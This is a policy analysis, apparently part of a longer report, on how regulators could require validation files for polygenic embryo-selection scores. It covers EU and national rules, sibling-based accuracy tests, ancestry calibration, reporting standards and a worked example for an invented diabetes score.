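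An American company can't necessarily avoid these requirements by keeping its software in the United States, because the regulation also applies to companies that commercially use a test to provide an online diagnostic service to someone in the EU. It is less clear whether a few cells from an embryo count as a specimen "derived from the human body", or whether an IQ prediction is medical.

The EU's AI Act could add to these duties. It treats medical and diagnostic AI products as high-risk if they need a notified body's review, as class C genetic tests do. The developer would have to use data that represent the people the system is meant for and state its accuracy in the instructions, including for specific groups where appropriate. No embryo score will have to meet these requirements before August 2, 2027, their original start date for such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission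 proposed delaying them by up to a year.

A polygenic score, which is a weighted sum, might also escape the Act because it is too simple to count as AI. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded some long-established methods, such as certain uses of linear regression, from the definition of AI. A company that advertises its score as AI could therefore argue to regulators that it isn't. That argument would be weaker for a score whose weights come from a neural network.

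For now, national laws on embryos matter more than either regulation. A clinic in a country that forbids this kind of selection could not use a score even if it had passed every European check.

### Bans and openings elsewhere

Germany allows genetic tests on embryos only when the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or to detect serious damage likely to end in stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics commission must approve each case, and testing outside these limits is a crime. Ishii concludes that Germany, France, Italy, Spain, China, Japan and Australia probably do not permit polygenic selection. This is uncertain because these countries mostly wrote their rules for single-gene and chromosome tests. Australia's national guidelines, for example, recommend embryo testing to avoid serious genetic conditions, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall,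 smart child?*, but a polygenic score estimates the chance of developing a condition later.

Russia may be an exception among the nine countries with limits. Its rules are less clear, and Ishii thinks they might allow couples to select against a polygenic disease with high heritability. But high heritability would be a poor test of a score's accuracy, because a score may capture only a small part of that heritability, as with schizophrenia.

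The United States is the only one of the ten with no specific regulation of embryo testing, just the opinions of professional societies. Ishii points out that one of these, ASRM's support for testing embryos for single-gene conditions that begin in adulthood, could be used to justify polygenic tests for late-onset diseases. A clinic that ignores ASRM's later opinion against polygenic screening breaks no law.

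## What to require before a predictor is sold

Nearly every test an embryo score needs already exists, and companies run some of them on some of their products. But no American rule specifies which tests they must run, who runs them or what customers see. A regulator could fill that gap by requiring a file on each score before sale, with ten items: the score's use, its version, its tester, its direct effect, its accuracy by ancestry, its expected gain, its effects on other traits, the wording customers read, a plan for re-testing and a registry of the children. If these items are badly written, a company could complete all ten while disclosing little, so the rule has to anticipate how sellers might evade the purpose of each one.

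### Use, version and tester

The file should first state the decision the score is meant to inform and the alternative to using it. For an embryo score, the decision is which of one couple's embryos to transfer first, and the alternative is the clinic's usual choice or a random pick. The decision determines which tests count, since a score for ranking embryos needs a sibling test and a score for deciding which adults get statins doesn't. A seller could state a vague purpose, such as "genetic information for family planning", and then submit whatever accuracy figures look best, so the regulator should go by how the seller advertises the product.

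The company should then freeze one version of the whole product, so that customers get the version that was tested. Freezing only the weights is not enough, because changes to the ancestry adjustment or to the conversion of scores into risks can alter every number in a report. To check this cheaply, a regulator could order reports on a few reference genomes, as an ordinary customer would, and compare the risks with those in the file.

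Someone with no stake in the score should test it, on people whose data were not used to build it. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, Nucleus's preprint on Origin, lists among its authors the company's founder and Nathan Treff, who defended embryo scores for Genomic Prediction in the ASRM debate. Rivals have the opposite incentive, though they do find problems. After Orchid added an AUC without age (0.724) for its Alzheimer's score, Herasight pointed out that Orchid had left out the higher AUC without age (0.745) reported in the study it had used as a benchmark.

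A company could nominally meet a requirement for independent testing by hiring a contract laboratory and deciding what it tests. It would be better if the company paid the regulator and the regulator chose the tester. Trade secrets needn't prevent this, because the company can give the tester the predictor's weights under a confidentiality agreement. The tester can't tell from the weights who was in the training data, so at least one group of test siblings should come from a collection the company has never had access to.

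### Accuracy between siblings and by ancestry

For every trait the company offers to predict, the file should give δ, β and their ratio, each with a 95% interval, and the number of sibling pairs used to estimate them. If the company corrects for an unreliable test, it should give the figures before and after the correction. An average across traits would satisfy a loosely worded rule while hiding failures such as Herasight's osteoporosis score, which lost accuracy within families. A seller could also study very few siblings and truthfully report no significant drop in accuracy, so the file should state the smallest drop the study could have detected.

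The seller should provide the same figures for each ancestry group it sells to, along with a calibration check. The check should focus on high scorers, because recentring makes the group's average risk correct even when the individual risks are wrong. Suppose a seller tells people two standard deviations above average that their risk is 25%, when the score supports only 16%. With 200 such people, the observed share who are ill has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, small enough to detect the 9-point error. Finding 200 people within a quarter of a standard deviation of that score takes about 7,200 people from the group. A seller could avoid the check by pooling all non-European groups, which would let a good result in Latinos hide a bad one in people of African ancestry.

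### Gains, side effects and wording

A company should state the expected gain as the child's risk with and without screening, for one, two, three and five embryos, and should allow for failed transfers. Otherwise it can choose the most flattering case. Herasight found that Genomic Prediction's online calculator showed a 38% relative reduction in type 2 diabetes "selecting from 5 embryos", and that only a note visible on mouse-over mentioned that the calculation used unrelated people. Herasight put the reduction between siblings at about 27%. Herasight's own case study is accurate but also flattering, because few customers are like the couple it describes. Both partners have type 2 diabetes, and with ten embryos to choose from, screening lowers their child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points.

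The file should also give the score's effects on other traits. The regulator should write the list of conditions, because a company would naturally pick the ones that improve. For a score that predicts IQ, the list should include Parkinson's disease, because a 2022 study cited by Ishii found a causal link between higher IQ and a greater risk of the disease. The regulator should disregard a statement that the company "found no significant side effects" unless the file also gives the size of effect the search could have missed.

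Customers then need wording they can understand. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of scores for adults, recommends that reports describe risk as a probability and make clear that a low genetic risk is not protection. For behavioural traits, Straub, Harerimana and colleagues, in *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics*, prefer "genetic likelihood" to words like "potential", which suggests a fixed limit on what a child can achieve. Better wording helps, but a company could use every recommended phrase in its terms and still advertise with "have your best baby". A regulator can instead test what people understand. The company shows its advertisement and sample report to 200 prospective customers and asks them for the child's risk with and without screening. If 160 answer correctly, the share of all prospective customers who would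 do so is probably between 74% and 86%.

### Re-testing and a registry

The same tester should test any new version before release. But a company can keep submitting versions until one does well by luck. If it submitted 20 equally good versions whose test errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.022 on δ, the best would look about 0.04 better than it was. Real versions resemble one another, so the inflation would be smaller, but the tester should still limit submissions and keep some siblings in reserve.

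The last requirement is a registry that follows the children. It should record every embryo's score in each batch, which embryos the couple transferred, and later the child's own DNA and measurements. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* notes that European cardiologists want continuous monitoring of scores' validity and usefulness in adults. The case for monitoring is stronger for embryos because the first outcomes are years away. The registry could give useful results well before anyone gets heart disease. With Herasight's uncorrected δ of 0.355 for IQ, about 140 pairs of siblings who were both born after screening would give an 80% chance of distinguishing the score from a useless one. The number rises to about 360 if each couple transfers the two highest-scoring of five embryos, because those two have similar scores.

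A company could open a registry and enrol almost nobody, so the file should report the share of births enrolled. Ishii argues that parents should tell children that they were chosen this way, and that the children should be able to learn their scores, with genetic counselling, if they want to. A registry that parents joined on a child's behalf should therefore ask for the child's own consent once the child is an adult.

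### What the existing standards supply

Regulators could base some of these requirements on existing standards. *Improving reporting standards for polygenic scores in risk prediction studies* (Wand, Lambert and colleagues, 2021) presents the Polygenic Risk Score Reporting Standards (PRS-RS), which list what a study of a score should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for medical prediction models in general, whether they use regression or machine learning. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging whether a model was built well and tested fairly.

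None of the three asks for a within-family test.

| Item in the file | PRS-RS | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and alternative | Use, and comparison with existing models | Use, users and existing models | Whether the data match the intended use |
| Frozen version | Public weights | Full model, or a note that it is proprietary | No |
| Tester without a stake | Separate test people, but any tester | Conflicts of interest disclosed | No |
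| δ, β and their ratio | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Accuracy by ancestry | Yes, with calibration | Yes, for key subgroups, with intervals | Whether the data are representative |
| Expected gain from choosing an embryo | No | No | Net benefit, but not for embryos |
| Effects on other traits | No | No | No |
| Wording for customers | No | No | No |
| Re-testing after updates | No | Results of any update made during testing | No |
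| Registry | No | No | No |

The omission is understandable because the standards are for models that help doctors deal with unrelated patients. PRS-RS lists risk prediction, diagnosis, prognosis and treatment as the possible uses of a score, but not choosing between relatives. The closest item in TRIPOD+AI is a request to describe how accuracy varies between clusters such as hospitals or countries, which is different from measuring accuracy within a family.

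An informed assessor could still raise the problem using PROBAST+AI. One of its questions is whether the people in the test match the assessor's intended use, so an assessor who knew that embryos are siblings could mark down a test on unrelated people. Another is whether every predictor was available when the model was meant to be used, which counts against an Alzheimer's figure that relies on the age of adult volunteers. Moons and colleagues name regulators among their intended users, for reviewing software that counts as a medical device. But a tool that depends on the assessor noticing the problem is weaker than a rule. One extra line in PRS-RS would supply that rule, requiring δ, β and their ratio, with intervals, for any score meant to choose between relatives. Wand and colleagues expected the PRS-RS list to grow.

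A reporting standard can't make a score accurate. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist does not appraise quality, and a company could complete it in full for a useless score. The company could even answer "proprietary" to the item on the model. Wand and colleagues do not cover commercial secrecy, or the randomised trials and cost studies needed to show that a score does any good.

Voluntary standards haven't worked very well even in academic research. Before the standards existed, the PGS Catalog's developers reviewed 231 publications and found that about 40% gave too little information to recalculate the score, according to PHG Foundation's *Bringing order to polygenic score reporting*. *Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications* reports that documentation is still often insufficient and that shared guidelines are not widely adopted. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025)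 offers a way to score how complete a study's reporting is. A regulator could use it to reject incomplete files before reviewing the statistics.

### How many siblings a test needs

The standard error of δ shrinks with the square root of the number of sibling pairs. Herasight's two tests of its IQ score show how many pairs a given precision requires:

- In UK Biobank, 4,642 pairs gave a standard error of 0.0218. A standard error of 0.01 would need 4,642 × (0.0218 / 0.01)² ≈ 22,000 pairs.
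- In the ABCD study, 736 pairs gave 0.055. The same calculation gives 736 × (0.055 / 0.01)² ≈ 22,000 pairs.

That is roughly every sibling pair in UK Biobank, and fewer than a quarter of them have results for the IQ test that Herasight used. A regulator probably doesn't need so much precision. With ten embryos, a standard error of 0.01 gives the expected gain to within 0.3 IQ points. A standard error of 0.02 gives it to within 0.6 points and requires about 5,500 pairs, a realistic number for height, BMI or cognitive ability.

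Predictions of disease are much harder to test, because only pairs in which exactly one sibling has the disease count. For a disease with prevalence K, these make up about 2K(1 − K) of all sibling pairs, or slightly less because illness runs in families. The last column below gives the standard error for the proportion of these pairs in which the ill sibling has the higher score.

| Share of people with the disease | Informative pairs in 20,000 | Standard error |
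|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (type 1 diabetes) | about 140 | 4.3 points |
| 1% | about 400 | 2.5 points |
| 10% | about 3,600 | 0.8 points |
| 48.5% (hypertension) | about 10,000 | 0.5 points |

Four hundred informative pairs are enough to show that a score predicts better than chance, but not that it keeps its accuracy within families. With a liability R² of 5% and a disease that affects 1% of people, the ill sibling should have the higher score in about 62% of informative pairs, almost five standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. If the score lost a fifth of its effect within families, the 62% would fall to about 60%, a change smaller than the standard error. A test would need about 3,000 informative pairs, and so more than 150,000 sibling pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. For IQ, about 2,300 pairs would be enough.

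Herasight found simple sibling differences too weak for many diseases, so it also inferred the parents' genotypes, but that adds at most about a third to the effective sample. Pooling biobanks would help more. The 500,000 sibling pairs from 23andMe that Yengo and colleagues used would include nearly 10,000 informative pairs for a disease with 1% prevalence. But a regulator would have to negotiate access to the company's data, and much of the health information would be self-reported.

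For a rare disease, the company may only be able to report that the score predicts differences between siblings, but that its effect could be up to a third smaller than among unrelated people. It should then calculate its advertised gain from the lower end of the effect's confidence interval.

### Groups with too few siblings

The same rule can cover people of other ancestries, for whom sibling data hardly exist. The company takes δ from European siblings, multiplies it by the share of β that the score keeps among unrelated people of the customer's ancestry, and carries both uncertainties through to the gain. Here is the calculation for ten embryos with Herasight's IQ score, before correcting for the unreliable test:

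| Group in the ABCD study | Children tested | Share of β kept | Expected gain | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | Reference group | 100% | 5.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Hispanic | 1,985 | 89% | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| South Asian American | 42 | 88% | 5.1 points | 0.4 points |
| East Asian American | 136 | 59% | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |

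Under this rule, the company could tell a South Asian couple to count on only 0.4 points, even though its best estimate is nearly the European figure. This gives the company a reason to collect more data, which it would not have if it could advertise its best estimate regardless of sample size. For example, testing about 1,400 East Asian children would make the East Asian estimate as precise as the African American one, and would probably raise the figure the company could advertise.

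The method assumes that the score loses the same share of its effect within families in every group, which nobody has checked. The company should label these figures as estimates, both in the file and to customers. If the interval includes zero, or nobody has tested the score in a comparable group, the company should offer it only within a study that collects the missing data. People of under-represented ancestries could take part for free, since their data are worth more to the company than their fee.

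### Four ways to use the file

The strictest option is to allow embryo scores only in research. ASRM takes this position and wants an ethics board to supervise any use. According to Medical Xpress (2024), ACMG's statement calls for longitudinal studies before clinics offer the test. The best argument for research-only use is that it would produce the missing evidence about parents' decisions and protect couples in the meantime. The drawback is that some children would develop a disease that selection might have prevented. Suppose 5,000 couples a year, with five embryos each, would use a score with a liability R² of 21% for a disease that affects 10% of people. If every transfer succeeded, each year of delay would mean about 280 more cases. Companies could also use research to sell the test by charging participants, so the rule would need to limit fees.

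Approval before sale is well timed, because a couple can't undo the choice of an embryo. It might also have kept Epic's first sepsis model out of hospitals. But approval is slow and expensive, which favours large companies. Reviewers can also accept the wrong evidence, as a European assessor could by accepting accuracy figures measured in unrelated people. In the United States, Congress would probably have to act first, because a federal court struck down the FDA's 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests.

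A third option is to make companies publish the file and to punish false entries. This is cheaper and faster, and it uses the work of academics and competitors who already re-test scores. The penalty could be a refund to everyone who bought the affected version, which would total $6 million for a $6,000 product with 1,000 customers. The rule would have to allow for chance. If the company's test and the re-test each have a standard error of 0.02, their δs will differ by more than 0.055 only about 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, so only a larger shortfall should trigger a refund. A company could protect itself by declaring a wider interval, but that would reduce its advertised gain, which it has to calculate from the interval's lower end.

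A serious weakness of disclosure is that the penalty comes after people have chosen. A couple who transferred the wrong embryo, or went through an extra IVF cycle, would get back only $6,000. Many customers also won't read the file, and those who do may not know what δ is.

Parents could also decide for themselves. Couples already having IVF have to transfer some embryo first, and it is hard to see why they may choose it by its appearance but not by its genes. ASRM replies that respect for patients' choices doesn't by itself justify the widespread use of an unsettled technology. A more practical problem is that parents can't make an informed choice if no one has produced the information. In the hypertension case, even a careful customer couldn't have learned from the report that the score's liability R² was 0.6%.

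The best design probably combines the second and third options. A tester chosen by the regulator would check δ, accuracy by ancestry and calibration before sale, the company would publish the whole file, and buyers would get refunds if later tests contradicted it. A weak score for a common disease can prevent more cases than a strong one for a rare disease, so the regulator wouldn't need to set a minimum R². It could instead require the lower end of the interval for the gain to be above zero and leave parents to decide whether the score is worth the price.

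### Trait selection and customers abroad

An accuracy check could promote the scores that people object to most. IQ and height scores are easy to test because every sibling pair provides information, while testing a score for a disease that affects 1% of people takes about 70 times as many pairs to detect the same loss of accuracy. A regulator that judged only accuracy might therefore approve an IQ score years before a schizophrenia score. Companies would advertise the approval, and many customers would take it to mean that the state endorses choosing embryos for IQ. Straub and colleagues similarly worry that offering traits and diseases on one menu suggests that both have the same medical standing.

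ASRM says that trait selection is outside the scope of reproductive medicine and declines to discuss it. This leaves the most heavily advertised predictions without any professional guidance on accuracy, even though they are legal in the United States whether or not anyone checks them.

It would be cleaner for legislators to decide which traits companies may offer and for the regulator to check whether the permitted scores work. The file could state that it certifies only the accuracy of the figures and is neutral on whether to use them. Ishii suggests that some countries might eventually permit scores for serious diseases that start late in life and have no adequate treatment. That rule would probably allow scores for Alzheimer's disease but not for type 2 diabetes, which doctors can treat. But Alzheimer's scores are difficult to test. Herasight found only 461 people with the disease among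 the UK Biobank siblings it used, and most of those siblings are still too young to have developed it.

Strict rules may also send customers abroad, as when British couples sent their embryos' data to an American company. By Ishii's figures, the ten countries he compared carried out about 2.5 million IVF cycles in 2019, only 7% of them in the United States. Most potential customers for American scores therefore live in countries that restrict embryo testing, and American rules would affect them more than their own countries' rules would.

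National bans still have some effect, because sending data abroad takes effort and money, and many couples won't do it. But some will, which gives regulators a reason to publish files in a common format that foreign couples and their doctors can read. A country with a ban could also test the scores its residents buy abroad and publish the results, without allowing its own clinics to use the scores. Bans can also change. Germany and Italy once prohibited all genetic testing of embryos, but after public debate and court rulings they allowed it for serious genetic diseases.

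### A completed file for an invented score

The company, the type 2 diabetes score "Larkspur" and every number below are invented. The risks follow from the liability model, using the entries for δ and assuming that half of transfers fail.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Use and alternative** | Choosing which of one couple's embryos to transfer first, compared with a random pick from the same batch. Not for adults, and not a reason to start IVF. |
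| **Version** | Larkspur 3.1. The frozen version includes DNA processing, 6.8 million weights, ancestry adjustment, risk formula and report text. Reports on 12 reference genomes matched the file. |
| **Tester** | A university group that the regulator chose and paid from the company's fee. No member has shares in any embryo-testing company. The test siblings came from two biobanks that the company had not used. |
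| **Accuracy between siblings** | 20,000 pairs of European ancestry, 3,100 of them with one affected sibling. β = 0.42. δ = 0.40 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.44). δ/β = 0.95. The test could have missed a loss of up to 15%. |
| **Accuracy by ancestry** | South Asian: δ estimated at 0.28 (0.20 to 0.36), with no sibling test. African: 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.26), so not for sale outside a free study. East Asian: untested, so not for sale. |
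| **Calibration** | Among Europeans with a predicted risk of 18% to 22%, 19% had diabetes. Among South Asians with the same predicted risk, 21% did. |
| **Expected gain, European ancestry** | Lifetime risk of 10% without screening. One embryo: 10%. Two: 9.1%. Three: 8.2%. Five: 6.9%. |
| **Expected gain, South Asian ancestry** | Lifetime risk of 20% without screening. Five embryos: about 17%, calculated from the lower end of the interval. |
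| **Effects on other traits** | Choosing the best of five lowers the risk of heart disease from 8.0% to 7.7% and raises the risk of osteoporosis from 5.0% to 5.1%. Only the heart disease figure comes from siblings. No data for 4 of the 30 conditions on the regulator's list. |
| **Wording for customers** | "If you have three embryos, choosing by this score lowers your child's average risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to about 8%. Your child may still get diabetes, and a child from another embryo might not have." Of 200 people who read this, 164 could state both risks afterwards. |
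| **Re-testing** | The same tester checks each new version, at most twice a year. Version 3.0 had a δ of 0.38 on the same siblings. The company will refund all buyers of a version if a later test shows a significantly lower δ. |
| **Registry** | 412 of 530 children enrolled. Scores from cheek swabs of 100 children had a correlation of 0.95 with their embryo scores. No diabetes results expected before the 2060s. The registry will ask each child for consent at 18. |
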